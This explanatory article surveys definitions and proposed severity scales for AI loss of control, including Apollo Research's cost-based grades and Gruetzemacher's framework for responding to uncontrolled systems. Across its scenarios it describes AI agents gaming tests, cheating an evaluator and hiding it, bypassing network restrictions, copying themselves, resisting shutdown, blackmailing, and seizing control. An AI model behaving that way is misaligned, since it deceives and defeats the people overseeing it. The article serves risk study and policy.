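# Degrees of AI loss of control: how proposed scales separate minor deviation, bounded loss and permanent loss

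## What loss of control means, and why some researchers grade it

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some writers apply the term to any failure to direct a system, however brief. Others reserve it for cases in which regaining control would be difficult or impossible, with human extinction as the worst case. The concern is about as old as computing, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It has become a practical matter now that companies deploy AI agents, which use software tools to do things such as run code, send emails and buy things, as well as answering questions, and lawmakers have begun to write the phrase "loss of control" into rules.

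Other industries have no definition of loss of control that can simply be reused for AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, looked for one in fields with long safety records. They found that road safety uses the phrase for a car that swings away from the driver's intended path. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path, or a remote pilot being unable to command a drone. Nuclear regulators use it for both a runaway chain reaction and a mislaid radioactive source. None of these fields has had to deal with a machine that might itself cause the loss of control.

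### The competing definitions

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, contains one of the two definitions that most later work starts from. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also quotes the Code's next sentence, which lists possible causes, including misalignment (a mismatch between what the system pursues and what people intend), deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the system's goals. The definition does not specify how long the loss must last or how hard it must be to reverse.

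The other comes from the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the first edition, of January 2025, loss of control meant that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues instead require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

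Stix and colleagues had asked whether the old ending covered cases in which people can regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great expense. The new ending, in use since 2026, covers such cases if the expense is extreme, though the definition puts no figure on it. (Stix was a member of the 2026 edition's writing group.) Bengio and colleagues also distinguish loss of control from merely unintended behavior in present-day systems. They focus on active loss, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it. They discuss passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control, mostly in another chapter.

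Usage has not settled since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda published in July with more than 100 contributors, keeps the 2025 phrase about having no clear path and covers both active and passive loss. In September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) applied the term more broadly, to any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is close to the European wording. The UN General Assembly set up the panel, which has 40 experts. Yoshua Bengio chaired the Safety Report, sat on the Singapore steering committee and co-chairs the UN panel, so the differences are not really between rival camps.

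| Document | What people have lost | Condition on getting it back |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Anyone's control over one or more systems | No clear path |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Anyone's control over one or more systems | Extremely costly or impossible |
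| *Singapore Consensus*, July 2026 | Human control over advanced systems | No clear path |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, September 2026 | The ability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | None |

The differences in the right-hand column can determine whether a small incident counts as loss of control. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to write a program that passes a set of tests. The agent rewrites the tests so that a broken program passes, and the engineer notices and switches it off. Under the European wording, this can count as loss of control, because the engineer asked for one thing and got another, and so could not reliably direct the agent. Under either edition of the Safety Report, it cannot, because the engineer had a clear way to regain control and used it with almost no effort. Stix and colleagues make the same point with a test-cheating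 system.

The European reading depends on the word "or". The case counts as loss of control if losing any one of the three abilities is enough, but not if all three must fail, because the off switch worked. Stix and colleagues accept that the broad reading is possible but doubt that the drafters meant it. They surveyed loss-of-control scenarios in the research literature and found no concrete one with so small an outcome. They also point out that the Code lists loss of control among "systemic risks", which must have a significant impact on the EU market. This second argument is much stronger. Researchers tend to write scenarios about disasters, so the absence of small ones is weak evidence of what the drafters meant.

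### A line or a scale

Under all five definitions, an event either is loss of control or is not. An ordered scale has several ranks, like the degrees doctors use to grade burns. A third-degree burn is worse than a second-degree one, but not by any particular multiple. A scale still requires drawing lines, because each border between two grades is a yes-or-no test. Stix and colleagues, who propose three grades, say that none of their borders is exact.

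Even people who draw a single line between control and loss of control tend to grade informally. Bengio and colleagues note that the scenarios within their definition vary in severity, in how far their effects spread and in how fast they arrive. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declines to predict "severe" loss of control, which implies a milder kind that it does not define in its press release.

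One argument for grading loss of control openly is that it helps avoid false alarms. Stix and colleagues warn that applying the phrase to every agent that cheats on a test would be "crying wolf", and that the public may come to regard the whole subject as remote and speculative. They also want officials to recognise early warnings, since a failure that is easily stopped today may come from the same flaw that would be dangerous in a more capable system with wider access. Casper and Mindermann treat behaviour that undermines oversight as an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios, and say it is already a practical obstacle to safety testing.

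To avoid false alarms, researchers need to keep small failures out of the category of loss of control, but to catch early warnings, they still need to track them. A scale lets them do both, which is probably the best argument for having one. Apollo's lowest grade, deviation, includes small failures in the ordering without calling them loss of control. However, a scale can't show that small failures are warnings. Bengio and colleagues describe an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, and they conclude that nobody knows whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

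The remaining argument for grading is that responses should be proportionate to the event. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes what responders could do once a system is operating outside human control. Mild options include automatic kill switches and isolating the affected machines. Drastic ones include shutting down power infrastructure, which could cut off life-support equipment. A responder who knows only that an event "is loss of control" has no basis for choosing between these. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 Safety Report definition, so on this account even events that meet its high threshold need grading.

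Some of the variation cannot be captured on a single scale. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most writers on the subject never say what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry, despite having control over the fields. They therefore argue that control "is not a binary state" and that any claim about it has to specify who is in control and at what level. If a bank can no longer direct its trading agent but the regulator can still halt the market, the bank has lost control of its trading while the regulator has kept control of the market. A grade for the event therefore has to specify whose control it measures.

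The speed at which control is lost also complicates grading. Barrett and colleagues contrast sudden takeovers with dependence that accumulates over years. A scale for grading events suits sudden takeovers, but a gradual loss may include no event to grade. Stix and colleagues leave the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their scheme, and concede that it can be hard to identify when control was lost.

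A grade also does not settle who was at fault. The UN panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The panel presents the episode as a warning of one route to loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that this framing turns a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and draws attention away from ordinary liability. They may be right about liability, but it is a separate question from how bad the incident was or how hard it was to stop.

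### Harm, stopping and repair

Grading an incident requires asking how much harm it did, whether people can stop it, and whether they can undo the damage. The answers are often correlated, so the three questions are easy to treat as one.

Stix and colleagues define severity as how many people an event affects and how badly. Their other measure, persistence, covers both the difficulty of preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and the difficulty of interrupting the harmful process it has already started. The process can be hard to interrupt even when the system is easy to stop. If an agent brings about the release of a dangerous virus and its operators delete the agent the same afternoon, it will do nothing more, but persistence is still high because the epidemic continues.

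Persistence concerns whether the harm can be interrupted and does not cover repairing damage already done. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway. Standing the fallen dominoes back up is a separate task.

Containment and recovery are responses to an incident, whereas severity and persistence are features of it. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or getting worse, whether or not anyone has removed its cause. Gruetzemacher states that an AI system may still exist after containment, so long as it can no longer operate freely. Threat neutralisation must come next, before anyone relaxes the restrictions, or the situation will go back to where it was. Recovery, the last step, means restoring human control and repairing the damage. This sequence closely follows US government guidance on computer security incidents, and it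 depends on somebody noticing the problem. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the systems can do.

Two imaginary incidents show why the three questions need separate answers. In one, an agent deletes the only copy of a small company's records, and an engineer stops it within a minute. The harm is modest and the agent was easy to stop, but the records can't be recovered. In the other, an agent copies itself onto servers in a dozen countries and then does nothing. It has done almost no damage and left little to repair, but it could be very hard to stop. Whether it has done harm is also disputed, since Barrett and colleagues report a view that losing control of an AI is itself a harm. The more common view is that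 the loss is a hazard, a state that may lead to harm. A single ordered scale has to rank one of these incidents above the other, and the ranking depends on which question its designers care about most.

The published definitions concentrate on the second question. None of the five wordings in the table sets a minimum amount of harm, and regaining control does not necessarily repair the damage. Engineers might retake a power grid in a day but spend years dealing with the consequences of the blackout. Gruetzemacher observes that scenarios in which control is impossible to regain will vary in severity and will not always end in catastrophe. Apollo's scheme combines the two questions in its highest grade, strict loss of control, which is for events that are both maximally severe and beyond any future recovery.

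## Apollo Research's three grades and the money thresholds between them

Apollo Research's scale has three grades. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of disasters that other researchers had imagined and plotted them on a graph with two boundaries. An event that costs less than about $1.4 billion is a deviation. One that costs more but falls short of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) is a bounded loss of control. Anything more severe is a strict loss of control.

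Apollo Research turned to scenarios because existing definitions had not settled how bad an event must be to count as loss of control. It hoped that concrete scenarios would show what researchers mean by the term.

### How 130 works became 12 priced scenarios

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, looking mainly for ones that discuss the implications of future AI progress. They then applied three filters.

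The first filter kept only works that contain a scenario, meaning a passage with enough causal detail to explain how an outcome happens. Both stories and arguments could pass. In one story, American electricity companies hand much of the grid over to AI systems that turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. In one of the arguments, the philosopher Leonard Dung concludes from five premises that AI will probably lead to human extinction by 2100.

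The second filter kept only scenarios that concerned loss of control. Most of the works never use that phrase, so the researchers compared each scenario with the definitions in the EU Code, the 2025 Safety Report, the *Singapore Consensus* and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. A scenario had to fit only one of the four definitions, and forty did. The bill's wording is very broad and includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so small failures could have passed.

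The third filter kept only "concrete" scenarios, meaning those with enough detail to estimate what the outcome would cost. For about half of the final set, Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate for the same event or a very similar one, and they made their own rough calculations for the rest. They left out scenarios so uncertain that a single figure would have meant little. Of the twelve that remained, they graded eight as bounded, four as strict and none as deviation.

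The scale is based on only twelve scenarios, and they are not fully independent. They come from eight works, but half come from just two, which supply three each. These are a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell and a 2025 set of near-future stories by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. Two of Critch and Russell's scenarios are the best and worst endings of a single story about an automated economy that people struggle to shut down, so the same story counts once as bounded and once as strict.

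Stix and colleagues conclude that the literature mostly discusses bounded loss of control, but the evidence for this is thin. Twenty-eight of the 40 scenarios have no cost estimate and so don't appear on the graph, and nobody knows which grades they would have fallen into. The third filter also makes extinction scenarios more likely to be included, because the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort their sample. They don't estimate how likely any scenario is.

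### What the grades mean

In a deviation, an AI system briefly departs from what people intended. The departure causes inconvenience or limited harm, and people can stop it at little or no cost. Stix and colleagues classify two real failures from 2025 as deviations. In one, a coding agent deleted a database, and in the other, a shopping agent made an unapproved purchase.

Apollo Research counts only the two higher of its three grades of control failure as loss of control, which excludes deviation. It also infers that no AI-related event up to November 2025, when it published the scale, had been serious enough to qualify.

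Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage or suffering and that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one of Apollo Research's examples, an AI system escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other. The devastation would usually stay within a region or eventually stop. In another example, people can stop the system only by shutting down or replacing critical servers.

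Strict loss of control means harm from which society could never recover, whatever anyone did later. Human extinction is the main example. Stix and colleagues note that extinction meets even a very literal reading of the Safety Report's old phrase "no clear path to regaining control", since nobody would be left to regain it. They also argue that each government has a selfish reason to care how others handle AI, because events in one country could cause a strict loss for every country.

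### The two boundaries and the formula

The lower boundary comes from the Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011). Working with intelligence officials and other agencies, the department listed incidents that could test the whole country's preparedness. For some kinds of incident, it set a minimum economic loss. The minimum was $100 million for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires, and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, the highest economic threshold in the document. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion for inflation, to about $1.4 billion, and call the result the national risk assessment threshold.

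Apollo Research wanted the upper boundary to mark the point at which an event becomes an existential catastrophe. It could not find a published figure for that point, so it drew the line at the top right of the graph and described its position as illustrative.

The graph has severity on one axis and persistence on the other, each running from 0 to 100. Stix and colleagues convert dollars into points with this formula:

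score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The logarithm (log10) of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The score for a loss is the logarithm of its dollar amount divided by the logarithm of 5.5 × 10^14 (550 trillion), multiplied by 100. A loss of $1 therefore scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The lower boundary of $1.4 billion scores 62, because its logarithm is 9.146 and the logarithm of 550 trillion is 14.740.

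By the same arithmetic, $3 billion scores 64 and $120 trillion scores 95.5. Extinction, whose cost Stix and colleagues put at $543.5 trillion, scores 99.97, just below the maximum. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds 6.8 points, and each doubling adds 2.

Apollo Research chose a logarithmic scale because the costs vary so widely. It gives the range as $30 billion to $550 trillion, but its own list starts at $3 billion, which makes the range ten times wider. On a linear scale, everything except extinction and the worst pandemic would fall within the bottom few points. A logarithmic scale also reduces the effect of rough estimates, since a cost estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves a scenario by only 2 points.

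The drawback is that large differences look small. A loss of $100 already scores 14. The bounded grade spans just 38 points, although its costliest event could be almost 400,000 times as expensive as its cheapest. A pandemic that kills about a third of humanity is less than 5 points away from one that kills everybody, so anyone reading the graph by eye could easily conclude that the two outcomes are nearly the same.

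### What went into the prices

The table lists all the estimates and the scores calculated with the formula. The four extinction scenarios share a row because Stix and colleagues gave them the same monetary estimate.

| Outcome | What they priced | Estimate | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals money | The stolen money | $3 billion | 64.3 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes its users anxious | One year of extra US medical bills | $6.32 billion | 66.5 | Bounded |
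| AI systems running the grid cause blackouts | Undelivered electricity in the US and EU over three months | $2.26 trillion | 83.8 | Bounded |
| Military AI sets off a conflict with China | Lost world output | $5.5 trillion | 86.4 | Bounded |
| A security AI locks administrators out of critical systems | Two past hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89.0 | Bounded |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | Economic damage on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89.3 | Bounded |
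| People shut down a runaway automated economy | A fall in output on the scale of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 89.7 | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | Deaths of 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 95.5 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of two estimates of everything lost | $543.5 trillion | 100.0 | Strict |

The blackout estimate is a good example of how the calculations work. The story describes severe blackouts without saying how much power is lost. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. They then multiplied the missing electricity by what it is worth to the people who go without it, which they put at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The low assumptions give $0.82 trillion, the high ones give $3.69 trillion, and they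 took the average. (Their appendix prints the low figure as $0.82 billion. The slip matters to anyone reusing the numbers, because $0.82 billion would fall below the lower boundary and count as a deviation.)

The estimate for the security AI is much less certain. In the scenario, hospitals and ports slow drastically, so Stix and colleagues based their estimate on two hurricanes that had similar effects. Hurricane Maria caused damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual output in 2017, and the same share of US output gives the high estimate of $25.4 trillion. A similar calculation for Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, gives the low estimate of $1.28 trillion. The high estimate is about 20 times the low one, but they are only 9 points apart on the logarithmic scale.

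Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of extinction by averaging two figures. The first is $600 trillion, which the legal scholar Richard Posner calculated in 2004 by valuing each life at $50,000. The second is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, which they reasoned would be worth nothing with nobody left to own it. Posner's total implies 12 billion lives, but Stix and colleagues assume a world population of 8 billion when they estimate the cost of the lethal virus. Using 8 billion for both would cut Posner's figure to $400 trillion and lower the score for extinction by only about a point.

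A more serious problem is that the table's dollar figures are not quite comparable, because they measure different things. Stix and colleagues counted deaths for the lethal virus, economic damage for the terrorist release, and doctors' bills for the email assistant. For the conflict, they used estimates of disrupted trade and left out the direct costs of the fighting.

They say that several of the estimates are probably too low. For instance, the automated economy scenario describes "decades of economic dislocation", but they estimated its cost from the first three years of the Depression. Such errors seldom change a grade, because six of the eight bounded scenarios cost more than $2 trillion, over a thousand times the lower boundary. Only the theft and the email assistant are so close to that boundary that a different estimation method could change their grade.

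### One number on two axes

Stix and colleagues define severity and persistence separately, but they had only one cost estimate for each scenario. They found it too difficult to estimate a cost for persistence alone because few of the scenarios include much detail about how hard the harm would be to interrupt. They therefore used the same figure on both axes of their graph, so all 12 scenarios lie on a single diagonal line. The graph contains no more information than a list of the cost estimates in order.

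They argue that money can measure persistence because harms that are harder to interrupt tend to last longer, and longer harms tend to cost more. They cite research showing that the costs of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions rise with duration. This is reasonable as a general tendency but works less well for the AI scenarios. In *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, an AI system secretly infects nearly everyone with biological weapons and then triggers them, killing most people within hours. Nobody could interrupt such an attack, so its persistence is as high as it can be, but it does not last long.

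The two scenarios with the lowest costs show the problem with using one number for both purposes. In one, an AI system hacks into other computers and runs illicit copies of itself, which steal billions of dollars and use the money to bribe people. Anyone who tries to stop them has their bank account emptied and is harassed wherever they go online. In the other, an email assistant gradually makes people more anxious about writing to one another and quicker to take offence, and nobody notices for years. Stix and colleagues assumed that an extra 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, would develop an anxiety disorder, with medical costs averaging $2,305 a year per person. That comes to $6.32 billion a year, compared with $3 billion for the theft.

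The email assistant therefore ranks above the self-copying thief on both severity and persistence, which covers how hard an event is to stop. The severity ranking is defensible, since millions of anxious people may well be worse than a large theft, and the estimate covers only one country and a single year. But it is very hard to believe that the assistant is more persistent. Its makers could change or withdraw it once they understood the problem, whereas the thief fights back and has copies of itself elsewhere. Widespread distrust could outlast the software, and persistence does include the difficulty of interrupting a harmful process after it has begun, but the assistant scores higher only because the medical bills exceed the stolen money.

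Both scenarios are bounded, so the odd ranking does not affect their grades. Other cases could get the wrong grade. For example, the imaginary agent that lies dormant on servers in a dozen countries would score close to zero for persistence, because it has cost almost nothing. Stix and colleagues recognise this kind of danger in their later discussion of "suspended" loss of control, but their graph cannot show it.

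Apollo Research replies that severity and persistence are not equivalent in general, but are nearly so for the 12 scenarios it plotted. Its list of open questions begins with research on cases where the two differ. That is a fair answer if the graph only summarizes the literature. It is less satisfactory for grading a new incident, because a second axis would be useful when severity and persistence differ. A separate score for persistence would need its own unit, perhaps the time or money it takes to stop the system, as distinct from the damage the system does.

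### Deaths and dollars

In its 2011 assessment, the Department of Homeland Security based some of its thresholds on casualties rather than money. An accidental dam failure was a national-level event if it killed at least one person, and an armed attack or a bombing was one if it killed or injured at least one. Accidental food contamination qualified if it put at least 100 people in hospital and several states had to respond. The department set no minimum for some events, such as a nuclear terrorist attack, because public alarm could make them nationally important even with few casualties.

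Attacks on infrastructure are probably the closest match to many AI scenarios. The department's threshold for cyberattacks with physical effects was one death or $100 million in losses. Stix and colleagues mention the $100 million but omit the alternative of one death, and they use the higher figure for attacks on data as their own boundary. If an AI agent wrongly opened a dam's floodgates, killing five people and causing $50 million of damage, this would be a national-level event by the department's standard for dams but a deviation on Apollo's scale, far below the boundary.

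The department also declined to do what Apollo's graph requires. It put no dollar value on deaths. It recorded six kinds of harm separately, among them loss of life, psychological distress and environmental damage, and judged it infeasible to combine them into a single measure. Stix and colleagues took one threshold from this assessment and built a single measure around it. They had some excuse, since the department could draw on historical records and government models, while they had a dozen invented stories that rarely include casualty figures. (A later edition, the *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), updated the exercise, but the $1 billion in Apollo's scale comes from the 2011 version.)

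To score an event that kills people, a grader has to put a dollar value on each death. The only such value in Apollo's report is Posner's $50,000, which Stix and colleagues use for extinction and for the lethal virus. At that value, the lower boundary of $1.4 billion equals 28,000 deaths. If an AI system killed 20,000 people without damaging any property, the event would be valued at $1 billion and score 61, which makes it a deviation. But the verbal definition of a deviation is a small degree of harm or inconvenience, which 20,000 deaths clearly exceed, so any sensible grader would follow the definition instead of the score.

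US officials use a far higher dollar value per death. The value of a statistical life is what people are willing to pay for small reductions in the risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of being killed, the value is $10 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million, for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. At that value, $1.4 billion corresponds to about 99 deaths. The same boundary can therefore represent as many deaths as a bad plane crash or as many as the population of a town, depending on which value the grader picks.

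The $14.2 million is the transport department's figure and should not be treated as an official price for the whole government. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, is giving up its longstanding practice of calculating the economic benefits to human health when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

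The transport figure can't simply replace Posner's throughout, either. At $14.2 million a life, about 39 million deaths would add up to $550 trillion, the top of the scale. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but more than 99% of humanity would survive. Extinction would come to about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's economic output. The figure measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk, and it wasn't designed to value human extinction. It is still much better than Posner's for deciding whether an incident crosses the lower boundary, because that involves only dozens or hundreds of deaths.

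Stix and colleagues accept that economic impact may not be the best measure, and they suggest two others. One would give each affected person a number between 0 and 1 according to how badly the event damaged their health, and add up the numbers. The other would measure lost wellbeing. Either would let graders avoid putting a price on a life, but would not measure persistence. Stix and colleagues think that adapting them to AI scenarios would take a lot more research.

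### Permanent loss without extinction

Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their scale because they considered it too uncertain for their method, yet it is central to two of the four scenarios in the strict grade. Dung's argument concerns any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, also writes about AI systems disempowering people. Stix and colleagues priced both scenarios as extinction. This is reasonable for Dung, who thinks extinction is the most likely form of permanent disempowerment. But Carlsmith, in the passage they quote, says only that extinction is "one salient route" to it. Without these two scenarios, the strict grade would rest on *AI 2027* and the worse of Critch and Russell's two endings.

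Money is a particularly poor guide to this kind of loss. Suppose AI systems come to make every important decision, permanently, while people go on living in comfort and the economy keeps growing. There might be no economic loss to enter into the formula. Yet many people would call this an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The event would then fit the definition of the highest grade without reaching the monetary threshold for even the lowest.

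The verbal definitions also leave a gap. Suppose nobody could ever remove an AI system from the internet, and it cost the world a few billion dollars every year. This would not be a bounded loss, because people could not contain it, or a strict loss, because the harm would be far from maximal. Gruetzemacher's permanent losses range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, but Apollo's top grade covers only the most extreme of these. Stix and colleagues list how to quantify disempowerment without extinction as an open question. A better estimate probably wouldn't close the gap, because the top grade requires both the greatest possible harm and permanence, and an event can have one without the other.

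### How much the numbers are meant to decide

Stix and colleagues mean the boundaries to provide intuitions, and they expect later research to divide the bounded grade more finely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's own summary, describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". Most of the objections above are much weaker against an approximate taxonomy, because a deleted database, a continent-wide blackout and human extinction clearly belong in different categories even without a formula.

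But Apollo Research also recommends in the summary that policymakers distinguish between the three grades in laws and other official documents, because different legal obligations, standards and responses suit each one. This requires more precise boundaries than intuition can supply. A company that has to report a bounded loss of control, but not a deviation, needs to know which one occurred. Lawmakers could keep the three descriptions and write their own thresholds, with deaths and difficulty of containment listed separately from money. This would be closer to what Homeland Security did in 2011, and it seems a better starting point than the $1.4 billion threshold.

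Little published work has challenged the thresholds directly. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control rarely say what control is. Their complaint is about the field in general, but it has some bearing on a scale that measures control in money. Later work from Apollo and its co-authors addresses other questions. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, take up the more practical half of the 2025 report, which is about limiting the tools and permissions that an AI system receives. The post that introduces Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that people have lost control of an AI system and its effects, and does not mention the three grades or any sum of money.

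Gruetzemacher, who builds on Apollo's idea of a taxonomy, also uses no money thresholds and starts instead with whether people can regain control at all.

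## Gruetzemacher's scale, based on how hard control is to regain

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, published this framework for managing an AI system already operating outside human control. Most safety research tries to prevent that situation. Level 1 of the framework's three levels separates losses of control that people could reverse at extreme cost from those they could never reverse. Level 2 covers whether the AI system is working against people, and Level 3 covers how much infrastructure they should be willing to shut down in response.

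### The three levels

Level 1 has two grades, based on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible", the two alternatives in the 2026 Safety Report's definition. An extremely costly case needs a plan for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering afterwards. No response could succeed in an impossible case, so people can only prepare in advance to make control recoverable if the same event occurs.

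Level 2 divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control, perhaps because it seeks power. In an accidental case, people lose control because of how they use AI systems and connect them to one another. They might depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or can't agree to switch it off. Systems might interact too fast for anyone to intervene. They might also start to coordinate without anyone planning it, and compete for electricity or money until supplies run out.

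Level 3 has three classes, based on which infrastructure shutdowns an incident would justify. Any AI system operating on a global scale depends on data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, so people can stop it by cutting these off. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do to everyone else, from least to most.

| Class | What the incident merits | Measures in adversarial cases | Measures in accidental cases |
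|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local steps, up to disrupting one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed-off environments, compulsory human approval |
| 1 | Nontrivial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing |
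| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the borders between the classes are not sharp, but expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many copies of a system, or many systems acting together, so responders could seldom end it by shutting down just two or three data centres.

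A Class 2 response could itself be one of the worst disasters in history. Gruetzemacher expects it to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and suggests reserving it for when humanity is about to lose its power to decide its own future. It also might not work. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the mainland United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield some of the equipment, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Vermeer also considered shutting down the global internet, which would severely disrupt essential services and probably still leave parts of the network running. The label "extremely costly" implies that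 people can regain control if they accept enough harm, but nobody knows whether that is true for a system that has spread around the world.

### The eight scenarios

Gruetzemacher uses one two-by-two matrix to divide the adversarial cases into four types, and another to divide the accidental cases into four. One axis in both matrices is entrenchment, or how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. The other axis in the adversarial matrix is the system's strategic capability. In the accidental matrix, it is how fast events unfold and how tightly the systems are coupled, meaning how quickly trouble in one reaches the next.

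| Type of case | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, low capability | *Nuisance rogue:* a system resists shutdown but can't seriously hinder containment | *Swarm:* many modest, self-copying agents occupy cloud servers and consumer devices |
| Adversarial, high capability | *Self-exfiltration window:* a capable system has just escaped but still relies on identifiable machines | *Rogue AI:* a sophisticated, power-seeking system actively resists control and prepares for countermeasures |
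| Accidental, slow | *Sub-LOC:* oversight weakens or partly fails, but a straightforward path to full control remains | *Slow capture:* people gradually lose control through years of growing dependence |
| Accidental, fast | *Cascade event:* a failure or feedback loop spreads faster than people can react, as in a stock market flash crash | *Emergent autonomous dynamics:* systems across several kinds of infrastructure start to reinforce one another's behaviour |

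The adversarial matrix shows why a system's capability is a poor guide to how hard it is to stop. The agents in a swarm are unsophisticated, but they are so numerous and widely spread that removing them all is difficult. A much more capable system may be easier to stop if responders reach it before it has established itself elsewhere. In the accidental matrix, cascade events fall in the fast, tightly coupled half, even though Gruetzemacher describes the systems involved as "loosely coupled". Speed seems to matter more than coupling in deciding where a case belongs.

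Sub-LOC also fits the framework awkwardly because, as its name implies, it falls short of loss of control (LOC). The framework defines LOC as a state in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but in Sub-LOC a straightforward path back to full control remains. Sub-LOC includes largely the same cases as deviation, the lowest of Apollo's grades. It is a useful label for incidents that responders should leave to ordinary procedures, but it belongs outside the extremely costly branch.

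Class 0 has a similar problem. It includes events that developers can trivially stop without outside help, yet Gruetzemacher says that incidents in every class can be extremely costly to regain control from. In one example, an agent in a data centre releases malware that exploits many previously unknown software flaws, and its operators notice and terminate the agent. The malware may have done great damage, but stopping the agent was easy. If that counts as "extremely costly", the term refers to the harm, and Level 1 no longer measures only how hard control is to regain.

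### Automatic breaks and authorised steps

For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic safeguards that people set up in advance. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Suppose thousands of trading agents react to one another's sales and drive a market down, though none is trying to cause a crash. A halt stops the chain of sales, and people can then investigate and reopen the market, perhaps after disabling whatever caused the agents to coordinate.

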